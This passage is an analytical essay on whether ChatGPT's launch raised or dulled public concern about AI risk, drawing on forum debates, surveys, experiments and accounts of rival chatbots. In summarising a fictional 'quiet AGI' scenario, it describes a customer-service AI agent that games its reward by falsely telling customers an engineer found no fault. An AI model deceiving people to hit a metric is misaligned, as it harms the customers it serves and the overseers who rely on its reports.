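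A reader commenting on Critch's post complained that ChatGPT had brought in a flood of venture capital. The commenter who had praised ChatGPT asked in reply whether there was any way to get public concern without the hype, since people were calling for regulation partly because they could see how much money was being invested. The commenter thought the hype was inevitable at some point, and that it was better to have it early, before computing power became even cheaper.

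### Whose time the release used up

By far the largest number in these discussions comes from the commenter with the two models, who thought that OpenAI had used up three to seven years. The commenter was estimating how much later anyone would have developed something like ChatGPT if OpenAI had never scaled GPT-2 up into GPT-3 and never invested in RLHF. It would be a mistake to put this figure into the formula as the time lost by releasing ChatGPT, because in that scenario the technology itself arrives years later. The commenter called the figure "just my eyeballing" and asked for better ones.

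Even in that world, the public does not obviously lose any lead time. The commenter chose ChatGPT as the yardstick because it was the main point when the world "woke up" to AI. If something like it had arrived three to seven years later, the public would have woken up that much later too, and *e* and *d* would be about the same.

The commenter still counted the lost years as a serious harm, which is consistent because some people were already engaged with AI risk. Critch wrote that he became worried in 2010, after the AI researcher Andrew Ng convinced him that AGI would arrive within their lifetimes. For someone in his position, *e* is zero, and every week that OpenAI takes off the time remaining is lost. The same release can therefore lengthen the public's lead time and shorten the specialists'. This probably explains some of the anger at OpenAI among safety researchers, though Critch did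 not share it.

Another reader replied that the specialists had lost less than they thought. The reader argued that most research on controlling AI before language models would have been a dead end, so extra years of it would have been "mostly useless anyway". Earlier writers had tended to assume that an AGI's mind would work like a computer program, and they worried that it would carry out requests in some literal and disastrous way. A system built on a language model has a good chance of understanding what the person meant. Language models also gave researchers something like experimental data for the first time, where before they had mostly had armchair theories.

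The commenter with the two models restated this reply, saying that the period that matters starts when people can make "real technical headway on the problem", which may be long after they first notice it. OpenAI may have brought AGI closer, but it also made that period start earlier. Without language models, that period might have started only just before AGI, or never. The other reader agreed with the restatement.

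Whether this vindicates OpenAI depends on how language models and AGI are connected. If AGI could have arrived without language models coming first, then developing them early may have created extra preparation time. But if language models always arrive a fixed number of years before AGI, bringing them forward brings AGI forward by the same amount, and again no preparation time is gained. The commenter guessed that this second case was close to the truth, because language models are impressive and useful enough to drive the development of AGI themselves.

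The reply defends developing language models better than it defends releasing ChatGPT, since safety researchers could already study GPT-3 and its successors. It may be stronger for political preparation. Legislators struggle to draft laws about systems they cannot picture, so useful preparation may start only when a product makes the subject concrete.

The formula also gives every week equal value, but Christiano does not. In a footnote he added later, he wrote that bringing "a ChatGPT-style wakeup" forward by a week did no major harm and might even be good, because people were doing so little each week in 2018 to reduce the risk. If early weeks are worth so little, a few extra weeks of public attention in early 2023 were not worth much either, unless somebody used them to start a slow process, such as legislation or an international agreement.

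### Whether a later product would have alarmed anyone

All these calculations assume that some later product would have scared the public about as much as ChatGPT did. If that is wrong, *e* could be years.

The reader who passed on the argument from the private chat had doubts about this. Bing's chatbot and GPT-4 followed ChatGPT within fifteen weeks, and people could see that AI was advancing quickly. The reader thought that if similar products had come out further apart, people might have got used to each one without really noticing the trend.

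This is a plausible defence of what OpenAI did, but an awkward one for OpenAI to use. It depends on the rapid series of launches having caused the alarm, and critics point to rapid launches when they accuse the company of starting a race. It also conflicts with the company's stated reason for iterative deployment, which was to spare the world sudden shocks. If the shock caused the alarm, fewer people would have been alarmed had the policy worked better.

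Others think a strong public reaction was close to inevitable. In *We might be missing some key feature of AI takeoff*, Lukas Gloor (2024) criticised himself for not having predicted it. He had made a similar mistake with Covid, overestimating the effect of lockdowns because he forgot that people who read about crowded hospitals would stay at home anyway. In both cases, he thought, he had forecast one development but neglected how people would respond to it. He found a world with AI as good as ChatGPT in which nobody new became worried "incongruent", like a city with overflowing hospitals and full restaurants.

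A reader of Gloor's post called the general error "sleepwalk bias", a tendency to underestimate how much people will react to dangers they can see. If Gloor is right, public attention to AI risk came more from the technology's progress than from OpenAI's decision to release a particular product. He thought this attention had become foreseeable at some point between GPT-2 and GPT-3, well before ChatGPT existed. But he was writing a year and a half after the event, and he acknowledged that hindsight might be misleading him.

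Another reader thought the world Gloor had called incongruent was "actually quite plausible". ChatGPT could have convinced people that AI is helpful, safe and easy to control. Policymakers could have become excited about the benefits, respected academics could have declined to sign anything about extinction, and the British government could have held a summit about promoting innovation. The reader suggested that people who were already concerned about AI safety had helped prevent this through their work.

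Both views could be partly right. A chatbot that millions of people use was bound to get some reaction, but Gloor's comparison with Covid makes the reaction look more predictable than it was. People can see the danger in a crowded hospital, but they may need a scientist to explain why a chatbot that writes a decent poem is worrying.

### A quiet path to advanced AI

*The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline*, a 2025 forum post, describes an imagined world where no such explanation was available. Nobody takes AGI seriously outside science fiction, Geoffrey Hinton never becomes worried, and DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic do not exist. Investment starts far more slowly. Cloud-computing companies first sell large language models to businesses as a dull service for handling help-desk queues and procurement emails.

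AI systems fail in this world, but nobody connects the failures. A telecoms company rewards its AI agent for closing complaints quickly, and the agent learns to tell customers that an engineer has already visited and found no fault. A hospital chain's agents write discharge plans in jargon that nurses copy without fully understanding, and some patients die, though nobody notices at first. Each time, companies add a monitoring screen or a new template and carry on. Journalists report the failures, but without a larger story to fit them into, the public grows indifferent.

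Then somebody notices that making models bigger works extremely well. By 2027 companies are spending billions on it, using much better chips than in 2024, and deploying the results internally while outsiders think progress has stalled. After "a slower ramp but a far more explosive ending", the story catches up with *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario in which AI surpasses people within a few years.

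In terms of the formula, engagement comes years later in this world but dangerous systems come hardly any later, so nearly all the lead time disappears. This is the overhang argument on a larger scale. But the post's author says that "none of this is evidence" and offers the story as a caution against an equally fictional default, in which everyone simply has more time without OpenAI and its rivals. A commenter on Critch's post had imagined something close to that default, in which DeepMind worked "quietly and slowly" towards AGI and fully understood the danger before the public or investors became excited. Neither story shows which outcome is more likely.

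Readers of the quiet scenario also suggested ways the alarm might still have come. One imagined that a company selling AI companions would rediscover large language models, some users would kill themselves, and politicians would start asking what values the chatbots had. The reader conceded that this was unlikely, given how little anyone had done about Meta's badly behaved chatbots in the real world. The scenario's author added that clever people still dismiss language models as mere mimicry after years of hearing the case against that view, so engineers who had never heard it could easily treat every failure as just another bug to fix.

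The story removes the people who were worried about AI as well as the companies that frightened everyone else, so it is limited as evidence about the effect of ChatGPT's launch alone. By November 2022, those people had already written the books and papers that the pause letter cited four months later. If Google or anyone else had released the first popular chatbot in the summer of 2023, the same scientists would have been there to explain what was alarming about it.

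## The case that chatbots dulled concern, and what studies of users show

If popular chatbots don't make people worried about AI, it matters much less how soon a rival would have replaced ChatGPT. Some people suspect that chatbots reduce worry, or that they raise it for a while and then reduce it. People might get used to chatbots, judge all AI by a chatbot's everyday mistakes, or be reassured by a disappointing launch. A successful chatbot also brings in money and users, which gives many people a reason to oppose restraint however worried they are.

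### Small steps or a single jolt

Suppose AI becomes dangerous over twenty releases, each slightly more capable than the last, and the first nineteen do no harm. Someone who tries them all learns nineteen times that a new AI system is nothing to worry about, and the twentieth looks much like the nineteenth. OpenAI also relies on small steps in its case for iterative deployment, but it assumes that people use the time to adjust. People can also just stop being surprised by AI, and it is easy to mistake that for being prepared even when no law or precaution has changed.

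A LessWrong commenter agreed with OpenAI that the public should be able to try AI models, but was unsure whether releases should be gradual or "lumpy". The commenter said OpenAI should arguably have held back ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, until 2023 and released it alongside GPT-4. The commenter expected that rivals such as Google DeepMind would then have sped up a few months later, and didn't think the delay would have hurt the public's awakening.

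Another reader objected that the awakening would have come later too, since ChatGPT caused it. The commenter thought, without being certain, that the extra shock of going straight to GPT-4 would have made up for the delay. A further reply was that OpenAI would still have had to limit access to GPT-4, so most people would have formed their idea of AI from GPT-3.5 anyway. This objection is strong because OpenAI did at first limit GPT-4 to paying subscribers. A more startling demonstration would probably also have impressed investors more, so the race might have started later but moved faster.

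A Dutch survey from ChatGPT's first year gives habituation some support. In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) questioned the same adults several times between January and October 2023. Over that period, people who had heard of ChatGPT came to expect it to have slightly less influence on society, and their views of that influence became slightly more positive. The researchers, who were looking for a moral panic (a short burst of exaggerated public alarm), had predicted the opposite.

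GPT-4, the pause letter and the extinction statement all appeared during those months, so expectations declined while the technology improved and the warnings became more prominent. Habituation would explain this, but so would an exaggerated first impression that wore off. The analysis also grouped people who had used ChatGPT with people who had only heard of it, so it can't show whether using it caused the decline.

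People may also get used to warnings. During the wave of attention in 2023, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum imagined what would follow if dangerous AI were more than ten years away. By 2028, people would have enjoyed several years of benefits, while scientists, company heads and politicians would have staked their reputations on a catastrophe that had not arrived, and the "whole 2023 furore" would look a bit silly. ChatGPT's release would then have drawn attention too early to do much good and made it harder to attract later. This worry depends on AI progressing slowly, because people have less time to tire of warnings if dangerous systems come soon.

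### Everyday mistakes and disappointing launches

Someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals learns how well AI plans meals, but not how well the most advanced systems write software or design proteins. If the chatbot recommends a restaurant that doesn't exist, that person has a vivid reason to think AI is unreliable.

A 2025 forum post made a similar argument about "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering. It described ChatGPT as a fairly effective warning because most people had never seen anything like it. According to the post, reasoning models were also a large advance, but they seemed only marginally better once everyone was familiar with chatbots. Only people who followed AI closely, or whose technical work was hard enough to show the difference, would notice it.

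This account plausibly explains why people underestimate what AI can do, but people can be unimpressed by AI and still worry about it. *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption* (2026) followed employees of an American state transport department through an eight-week trial of Microsoft's Copilot assistant. After using it, they rated it less useful than they had expected. They also became less concerned about its accuracy and about privacy, but more concerned about jobs and skills. If everyday mistakes reassured people, one would expect the employees to have become more worried about accuracy and less worried about their jobs.

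Failures can also teach people about risk. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) asked members of the public how AI's failures could cause harm in particular situations. Earlier research had suggested that many people knew of only a narrow set of dangers to society, but these participants described a wide variety. Still, mistakes that people can picture will probably draw their attention to misleading advice sooner than to loss of control.

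A disappointing launch could reassure people who treat each new product as a measure of progress. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 to a poor reception. The newsletter Transformer wrote that the worst consequence might be "a false sense of security" among people such as David Sacks, then the White House's "AI czar". It argued that GPT-4 and OpenAI's later reasoning models had greatly changed the conversation about regulating AI, and that GPT-5 might have reversed much of that change.

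The forum post took the same view and stressed that progress had not slowed. If officials become more or less concerned with every launch, they can't plan for anything that takes years. The post's proposed remedies included demonstrations that people can try for themselves and a legal duty on companies to tell governments when they expect a jump in capability. The legal duty would help more, because officials who know what a company is developing have less reason to draw conclusions from a bad launch.

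The post acknowledged that an impressive release can undo the effect of a disappointing one, so a bad launch does lasting damage mainly when an important decision falls between the two. Disappointing launches are also an odd objection to public release in general, since officials who never saw any products would have missed the impressive ones too.

### Customers and investors

People who worry about AI can still oppose limits on it. A company with a popular chatbot has revenue to protect, its investors expect growth, and its customers don't want to lose a tool they use every day. Oliver Habryka feared this kind of problem, that large investments by Microsoft and Google would make regulation harder to pass.

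In another forum discussion, one participant argued that AI laboratories would resist any regulation that substantially slowed their progress, but not regulation as such. Another thought this was far from obvious, because a rule that applies to every company need not hurt any one of them. That reply works well for a testing rule, which costs all competitors about the same, but less well for a slowdown. A company that has raised money on the promise of rapid growth suffers when growth stops, even if its rivals stop growing too.

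*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) followed 114 people for more than a year. By their own assessment they became more dependent on AI, and presumably would have found it harder to stop using it, while both their positive and their negative attitudes towards it weakened. This is close to what habituation should look like in an individual, though 114 people is too small a sample to draw many conclusions about the public. The loss of positive feeling also counts against the idea that chatbots dull concern by charming people.

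### Half an hour with ChatGPT

The best direct test of whether using a chatbot calms people is a British experiment from July 2023. In *Rage Against the Machine?*, Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2024) recruited 1,041 working-age adults who already had ChatGPT accounts through the polling company YouGov. They encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537 to do the tasks without it. The tasks were to improve an email about a workplace dispute, judge how persuasive two opposing texts were, and answer questions about a complicated text. Participants then gave their opinions on AI, their job prospects and government policy. Half finished the whole survey within about 28 minutes.

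The researchers had predicted that people who used ChatGPT would become more afraid of losing their jobs and more negative about AI. On average, using it did not change how much people feared losing their jobs. People who had used it were 5 to 8 percentage points more likely to see AI as good for themselves and in general, and 7 to 10 points less likely to call AI a serious threat to humanity or to want the government to limit some forms of AI.

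The average for job fear combines different results for women and men. Among women, the share who thought they would probably lose their job to somebody better with technology was 13% without ChatGPT and 7% with it. Among men, it was 8% without ChatGPT and 10% with it.

Using ChatGPT did not make people want less from government in general. The group that had used it supported state-funded retraining more strongly and placed itself further to the left. Haslberger and colleagues suggest that these people expected to benefit from AI themselves but thought others might lose out. Someone concerned mainly about unemployment could therefore see the result as a gain in engagement, while to someone concerned about extinction or loss of control it looks like dulling, since people became less likely to see a threat or want limits.

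The experiment measured attitudes right after the tasks, so the effect might have disappeared by the next day. The researchers also chose tasks that would show off what ChatGPT can do, and the vast majority of those who used it found it useful. A frustrating half-hour might have had a different effect. But everyone in the comparison group also had an account, and most had used ChatGPT at least occasionally, so the experiment may understate the effect of trying a chatbot for the first time.

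July 2023 was also early. *Does AI change what people expect from government*, a University of St.Gallen article about the research, notes that companies had not yet built such tools deeply into their work, and that people may become more afraid for their own jobs as AI improves and the losers become easier to identify.

The experiment can't measure the total effect of ChatGPT's release, because both groups had seen the same headlines and lived in a country where ChatGPT was already famous. A release could calm the people who use the product while alarming many more who read about it. If each of the 14% of American adults who had tried ChatGPT by March 2023 had become 7 to 10 points less likely to see AI as a threat, the share of all adults who saw it that way would have fallen by only 1.0 to 1.4 points, and frightening news coverage could easily have outweighed that. If the effect lasts,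 it could lower the national share by most of those 7 to 10 points once nearly everybody uses chatbots.

A smaller experiment found a narrower calming effect. *First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) compared people who had a short conversation with a GPT-3.5 chatbot in April 2023 with people who did not. Those who chatted feared the chatbot less, enjoyed it more, and saw its abilities more critically and realistically. They also feared AI less in familiar uses such as medicine, but not in more abstract or speculative ones.

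This seems to conflict with the British finding about threats to humanity, but the experiment had only 220 participants. With that many people split into two equal groups, an effect on a yes-or-no question has to reach roughly 13 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. The experiment could therefore have missed an effect as large as the British one.

Longer contact doesn't obviously have a larger effect. In another experiment, 52 people had friendly conversations with a chatbot for five days and kept a journal for comparison. They came to see the technology as more empathetic and alive, but their general attitudes to AI did not change.

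What people read about AI may affect their views more than direct experience of it. In 2023, researchers hired more than 1,500 American workers online and randomly assigned either an algorithm or a human manager to choose their tasks. Some of the workers then sorted experts' comments about AI, either favourable or unfavourable. Being managed by an algorithm made no detectable difference to workers' support for using AI in public policy. The comments did change their views, even when they contradicted the workers' earlier beliefs, and the change was still present days later. An algorithm that assigns work is not much like a chatbot, but the result fits the suggestion that ChatGPT's effect on the public depended heavily on who explained it.

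### Why users are calmer

In surveys taken at a single moment, people who use AI tend to like it more than people who don't, but these surveys can't show why. Using AI may have made people like it more, or they may have tried it because they already liked it. Something else, such as education or age, may also make people both more likely to use AI and more comfortable with it.

*Changes in public perception of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Isaksen, Schaarup and colleagues, 2025), a Danish study, reports answers from the same 5,899 people in 2022, shortly before ChatGPT was released, and in 2024. This allows at least a partial comparison of their views before and after the release. By 2024, 1,195 of them had used ChatGPT.

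| View of AI in healthcare | 2022, before ChatGPT | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits outweigh risks, people who had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 61.5% | 55.7% |
| Benefits outweigh risks, people who had not | 35.1% | 29.3% |
| Risks outweigh benefits, people who had used ChatGPT by 2024 | 2.7% | 7.2% |
| Risks outweigh benefits, people who had not | 3.5% | 6.6% |

In 2024, ChatGPT users were 26 points more likely than non-users to think that the benefits outweighed the risks. The gap had been just as wide in 2022, before any of them could have used ChatGPT, so the 2024 gap alone is not evidence that it reassured them. Both groups became more negative by the same amount between 2022 and 2024, and the share who thought the risks were greater rose slightly more among users.

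Isaksen and colleagues found signs that using ChatGPT moved undecided people toward a positive view. Among those who answered "don't know" in 2022, 29% of later users held a positive view by 2024, compared with 14% of non-users. A difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, sex, education and diabetes. But the undecided people who tried ChatGPT may have been more open to AI from the start, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out such differences. Among people who already had a view, they found no evidence that use made it more positive or more negative, though users were less likely to become unsure.

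The participants were 65 on average, about half had diabetes, and the question was only about healthcare, so their answers might have little to do with how younger people feel about extinction. But the same problem affects every comparison between people who chose to use a chatbot and people who didn't.

It can also create the opposite impression. The Phoenix Center, an American think tank, argues in a policy bulletin on workers' fears about their jobs that familiarity with AI "does not breed comfort but brings the matter home". Heavy users may worry because they have seen what AI can do. But they may also use it heavily because their jobs consist of tasks that AI does well, which would be a good reason to worry even if they had never used it.

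Widespread chatbot use and widespread worry can coexist. In *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025 and found that 93% had used a chatbot, 77% felt enthusiastic about the possible benefits and 70% felt worried about the risks. Even if every non-user was worried, at least 62% of the sample had used a chatbot and felt worried. At least 47% were both enthusiastic and worried.

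The participants came from an online research panel, and other British surveys found less chatbot use. Younger adults were the most likely to use chatbots for every purpose the survey asked about. But in the United States, Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reported that concern among young people was still rising. If using chatbots calms people, other influences must be strong enough to keep most of them worried.

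### Whether calm users are right

The discussion so far has treated a fall in worry as dulling, which assumes the worry was justified. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a reason to question that assumption in *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world greatly, but over decades and under human control. They expect AI to follow the same course because companies have to turn new methods into products, and people and institutions have to reorganise their work around those products.

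Narayanan and Kapoor point out that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also think exam scores exaggerate what AI can do. GPT-4's result on the bar exam shows little about whether it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge and a lawyer's job depends on skills that are much harder to test. They would rather see how well professionals work with a product in realistic conditions.

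If they are right, a lawyer who has used a chatbot for a year and become less worried may have learned something true. Using a chatbot can also reveal dangers. Narayanan and Kapoor mention the early Bing chatbot, whose developers evidently hadn't expected long conversations and so had missed how it behaved in them.

How much users can learn this way depends on when AI becomes dangerous. The essay treats AI's risks as arising mainly from deployment. If that is right, users are well placed to notice trouble. But people who fear loss of control often expect a system to become dangerous while its developers are still training it or using it internally. Nobody outside the company would have tried that system, and users would learn very little about it from a year of pleasant experience with its predecessors.

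The change in participants' views in the British experiment is also hard to explain as accurate learning. They became less likely to think that AI threatens humanity after using ChatGPT to edit an email and answer questions about two reading exercises. Those tasks may have taught them that ChatGPT is useful at work, but they contain almost no information about threats to humanity. A professional who, after months of use, loses an exaggerated fear of being replaced is much more likely to have learned something.

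### Extinction and present harms

Critics of AI hype complain that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms such as bias and false information. Others made the same complaint about the pause letter and the extinction statement.

In *Ask Me Anything*, Bareis (2026) argues that talk of apocalypse helped make chatbots famous. He studied company websites, statements by prominent technology figures, and *New York Times* articles from November 2022 to August 2024. In his account, the hype combined visions of doom or salvation, fascination with uncanny chatbots, a spectacle of rivalry between technology companies, and a habit of presenting language models as sources of knowledge. He says that hype often promotes "wishful worries", a term for problems that would be nice to have compared with the real miseries of the present. On this view, an executive who warns that AI could destroy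 humanity is also advertising how powerful the product is.

A 2023 editorial in *Nature* made the complaint about distraction, calling "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" unconstructive and asking for serious discussion of actual risks instead. *Big bang, low bar*, an article about how people assess risk in public debate, quotes the editorial to answer it.

One version of the complaint is a psychological claim that researchers can test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments in 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real news headlines and opening paragraphs in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the stories would differ in content but not in tone. Each participant saw either five stories on one theme (existential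 risks, immediate harms or benefits) or no stories. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these outcomes were, or how much they would matter.

People who read the stories about existential risk rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The stories did not consistently make them less concerned about immediate harms. In the first experiment, these readers also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harm. In the third, with 4,800 participants, people considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones whichever stories they had read.

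In the second experiment, people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which suggests that the reading distracted them from those harms. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after correction for the large number of comparisons. In the third and largest experiment, the same question produced a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which is indistinguishable from zero. The first result was therefore probably due to chance, though a small effect remains possible.

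*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post that cites the experiments, goes further and recommends assuming that claims of distraction are false unless there is evidence for them. That seems reasonable for individuals, who can easily worry about two things at once, but less so for institutions, which have to divide limited time and money. *Attention on existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a dispute about resources as well as attention. Five headlines in an online survey can't show how a newspaper fills its front page or how a government spends its research budget.

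Near-term concerns can also distract people from existential risk, as when Senator Blumenthal turned Altman's remark about a threat to humanity's existence into a question about jobs.

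## How soon another company's release would have had the same effect

If another company was about to launch a similar product, ChatGPT's release changed little, whether it alarmed people or calmed them. The lead-time calculations above used a forum reader's guess that rivals were six months away. Much testimony is now available about what those rivals had built by November 2022 and why they had not released it.

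### Google's chatbot

Google had a capable chatbot before OpenAI released GPT-3. The engineer Daniel De Freitas had started it as a side project called Meena, and Google described it in a research paper in early 2020. According to *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a *Wall Street Journal* report syndicated by Fox Business, the team wanted to release Meena at least in a limited form. Google's leadership refused, saying it did not meet the company's principles on safety and fairness.

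Noam Shazeer, who had helped invent the transformer, then joined the project. The team gave the chatbot more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA. In May 2021 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played a conference audience two recorded conversations in which LaMDA spoke as the dwarf planet Pluto and as a paper aeroplane. De Freitas and Shazeer pushed Google to release a public demo and add LaMDA to Google Assistant, which more than 500 million people used every month. Executives allowed experiments but no public demo, and the two men left in late 2021 to found Character.AI.

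Google considered releasing a version of LaMDA at its May 2022 conference, according to Blake Lemoine, an engineer who had come to believe that LaMDA was sentient. He said the company dropped the plan when his conclusions began to cause controversy inside Google, though he is not a neutral source on his own influence. Google also held back PaLM, a larger model announced in April 2022.

Google worried that releasing a chatbot would harm its reputation and its main business. In 2016 Microsoft had withdrawn a chatbot called Tay after users goaded it into praising Hitler, and some Google employees feared a repeat. Search advertising supplied most of the nearly $283 billion that Google's parent company took in during 2022. Mustafa Suleyman, who worked at Google at the time, recalled in ITPro's *LaMDA was ChatGPT before ChatGPT* that about half the people there were "brutal skeptics" who said LaMDA,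 Google's chatbot, would never be safe, would always make things up and would undermine search. The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT* reported that even in December 2022, after ChatGPT had become a hit, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and its head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that a company of its size had to move "conservatively" because of the "reputational risk". Google would still have had these concerns in 2023 if ChatGPT had not appeared.

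Insiders disagree about how good LaMDA was. Suleyman called it "genuinely ChatGPT before ChatGPT". Pichai was more reserved, saying in NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* in October 2025 that it still had many issues and that people would not have accepted it from Google. He thought that in "a different world" the company would probably have launched it "maybe a few months down the line". This is the most direct testimony about the delay, but it comes from an executive who has every reason to make Google seem close behind. Google had repeatedly turned down its own researchers since 2020, so a few months looks optimistic.

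### Anthropic, Meta and Character.AI

Anthropic had a working chatbot too. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) dates the first Claude's training to spring 2022, while Perrigo's 2024 *TIME* profile, *Inside Anthropic*, dates its completion to that summer. Anthropic decided to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told a podcast that he had feared a release would "kick off an arms race", and that by waiting "probably the world gained a few months" (reported by NDTV). He had been less sure when he told Perrigo that he suspected it was the right decision but that it was "not totally clear-cut".

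If Amodei is right about those months, Claude would have had much the same effect as ChatGPT, and we have one example of the delay in question. Anthropic held back its chatbot, and OpenAI launched one about three months later. This is only one case, though, and OpenAI was unusually willing to release products. Without OpenAI, Anthropic would have been unlikely to go first, because it had waited to avoid starting the race. It did give selected partners access to Claude in late 2022, according to *Timeline of Anthropic*.

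Meta was willing to release chatbots, but the public did not take to them. BlenderBot, which it opened to the American public in August 2022, flopped. In November, Meta released Galactica, a language model for scientific writing, and withdrew it after three days. Character.AI opened its chatbots to the public in September 2022, letting people talk to imitations of Socrates or to a generic psychologist.

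### GPT-4 was already on its way

The most likely replacement for ChatGPT was another OpenAI release. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and OpenAI planned to release it in early 2023 "along with a few chatbots" that would let people try it. *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!* (Picciano, 2023) reproduces in full the *New York Times* column in which Kevin Roose reported this. In mid-November, executives changed their minds. Some worried that rivals would release chatbots before GPT-4 was out, and they also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. They told staff to release a chatbot based on the older model within two weeks, and ChatGPT appeared thirteen days later.

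ChatGPT was a hurried substitute for a launch that was only a few months off. It is less clear which competitor OpenAI feared. One forum commenter gave about a 30% chance that someone at OpenAI had seen or heard about a demonstration of Claude. If so, Anthropic's restraint did less to prevent a race than Amodei believes. OpenAI's fear is some evidence that a rival's chatbot was close to release, though OpenAI may have overestimated its competitors. We now know that people at Google were still arguing about whether to release one.

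Microsoft was further along than Google. In *Building the New Bing*, Microsoft's head of search, Jordi Ribas, wrote that OpenAI had shared its next-generation model in the summer of 2022, which led the Bing team to explore building it into search. Microsoft had also been testing an earlier chatbot, codenamed Sydney, with users in India since late 2021. *Microsoft: This is how we integrated ChatGPT-style tech into Bing search* notes that some of them were complaining by November 2022 that it was rude. Microsoft therefore had a chatbot, a stronger model to run it on and a good reason to challenge Google before ChatGPT existed.

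### Launches that ChatGPT hastened

Four well-known chatbots or models followed within four months of ChatGPT. Some came out when they did because of ChatGPT, so the four release dates don't reliably show when the public would have met such systems without it.

| Product | When people could use it | Did ChatGPT hasten it? |
|---|---|---|
| Bing's chat mode | 7 February 2023, for a limited number at first | Possibly; the work began in 2022 |
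| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023, for paying subscribers | Probably not by much; OpenAI had planned on early 2023 |
| Bard, Google's chatbot | March 2023, after an announcement on 6 February | Yes |
| Claude | March 2023; Claude 2 reached the wider public in July | Yes |

Google declared a "code red" over ChatGPT and sped up many of its AI products. The company told Fox Business that it wanted to get Bard to testers even if the chatbot was not perfect, because there was so much excitement. Google CEO Sundar Pichai later said that when ChatGPT came out he "knew the window had shifted". He meant this as good news for Google, but it also means ChatGPT had lowered the standard a Google chatbot had to meet. Without ChatGPT, Google would have gone on comparing LaMDA with its search engine, which people expect to be right.

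Amodei said Anthropic could release Claude once somebody else had started the arms race. Baidu, the Chinese search company, was also preparing a chatbot for March. AI Now Institute's *What the OpenAI drama means for AI progress and safety* concludes that ChatGPT probably pushed others to deploy. The releases of Bard and Claude are therefore weaker evidence that ChatGPT was easy to replace, because they were partly effects of ChatGPT itself.

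GPT-4's release date is a better guide, though an imperfect one. OpenAI said, in a passage Willison quoted, that lessons from ChatGPT had helped it refine the model. Without ChatGPT, that work might have taken longer, but OpenAI would not have had to keep a product with 30 million users running at the same time.

### How much attention earlier systems drew

A replacement would also have had to get noticed, and several impressive systems released before ChatGPT had gone unnoticed by most people. Murayama, Miyazaki and colleagues collected 6.8 million tweets about AI tools in 14 languages, starting with GPT-3's release in June 2020, for *Linguistic Landscape of Generative AI Perception* (2024). English speakers posted a steady 100 or so tweets a day until April 2022, when OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which makes pictures from written descriptions. Interest in image generators then rose, but no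 tool drew more than about 10,000 tweets a day across all the languages until ChatGPT, which drew between 10,000 and 100,000.

*Public Perception of Generative AI on Twitter* (Miyazaki, Murayama and colleagues, 2023) counted English tweets about each tool up to 26 March 2023. Dividing each tool's total by the days since its release gives a rough comparison.

| Tool | Released | English tweets | Average per day |
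|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | June 2020 | 237,190 | 230 |
| Midjourney (images) | March 2022 | 350,419 | 950 |
| Stable Diffusion (images) | August 2022 | 230,264 | 1,070 |
| ChatGPT | November 2022 | 1,751,065 | 15,100 |

GPT-3's average is probably too high for the years before ChatGPT, since many people must have mentioned the older model while explaining the new one. ChatGPT's average covers only its first four months, when people talk about a hit product the most. But the averages differ by a factor of 65, so the gap would probably still be large after correcting for both.

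The number of tweets about AI measures attention, not worry. Miyazaki and colleagues found that the AI-related topic that grew most after ChatGPT's release was cryptocurrency, and that people were cheerful about it.

The worries that image generators caused were about particular harms. Critics of DALL-E 2 asked what pornographers and propagandists would do with realistic pictures on demand. Illustrators were the one occupation with a markedly negative view of the new tools, mainly because developers had trained them on artists' work. Most other people seem to have enjoyed them. In 11 of the 14 languages that Murayama and colleagues studied, tweets about image tools were more positive than ordinary tweets, while in 12, tweets about chatbots were more negative. The words "destroy" and "danger" stood out in the negative tweets about chatbots but were not common for other tools.

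Murayama and colleagues suggest that technology enthusiasts dominated discussion of image tools, while ChatGPT reached people anxious about their jobs. Part of the difference may be local, because Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in spring 2023 also lowered opinion. Still, a fluent conversation suggests that a machine might do your job or deceive you in a way that a picture of an astronaut on a horse does not.

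### The engineer who called LaMDA sentient

Lemoine's story was closer to the concerns that followed ChatGPT. In June 2022 he said publicly that LaMDA was sentient, and Google fired him in July, according to TechRadar's *In the wake of ChatGPT, Google is worried it's behind the times*. He had published conversations in which the program falsely claimed to have humanlike consciousness with a range of feelings, according to Fortune (2023). Google said that his concerns had no merit and that he had broken its rules on employment and data security.

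The story made LaMDA famous, as Pichai later acknowledged. Neither Twitter study counted mentions of it, so the episode is hard to compare with the others. But the argument was about whether a computer program had feelings, and people could answer no, as nearly every expert did, without asking what such programs might soon be able to do. Readers also could not test the program themselves. They had only an engineer's transcripts and Google's denial, and most people reasonably sided with Google. Six months later, people who used ChatGPT could see for themselves that a computer could hold a conversation.

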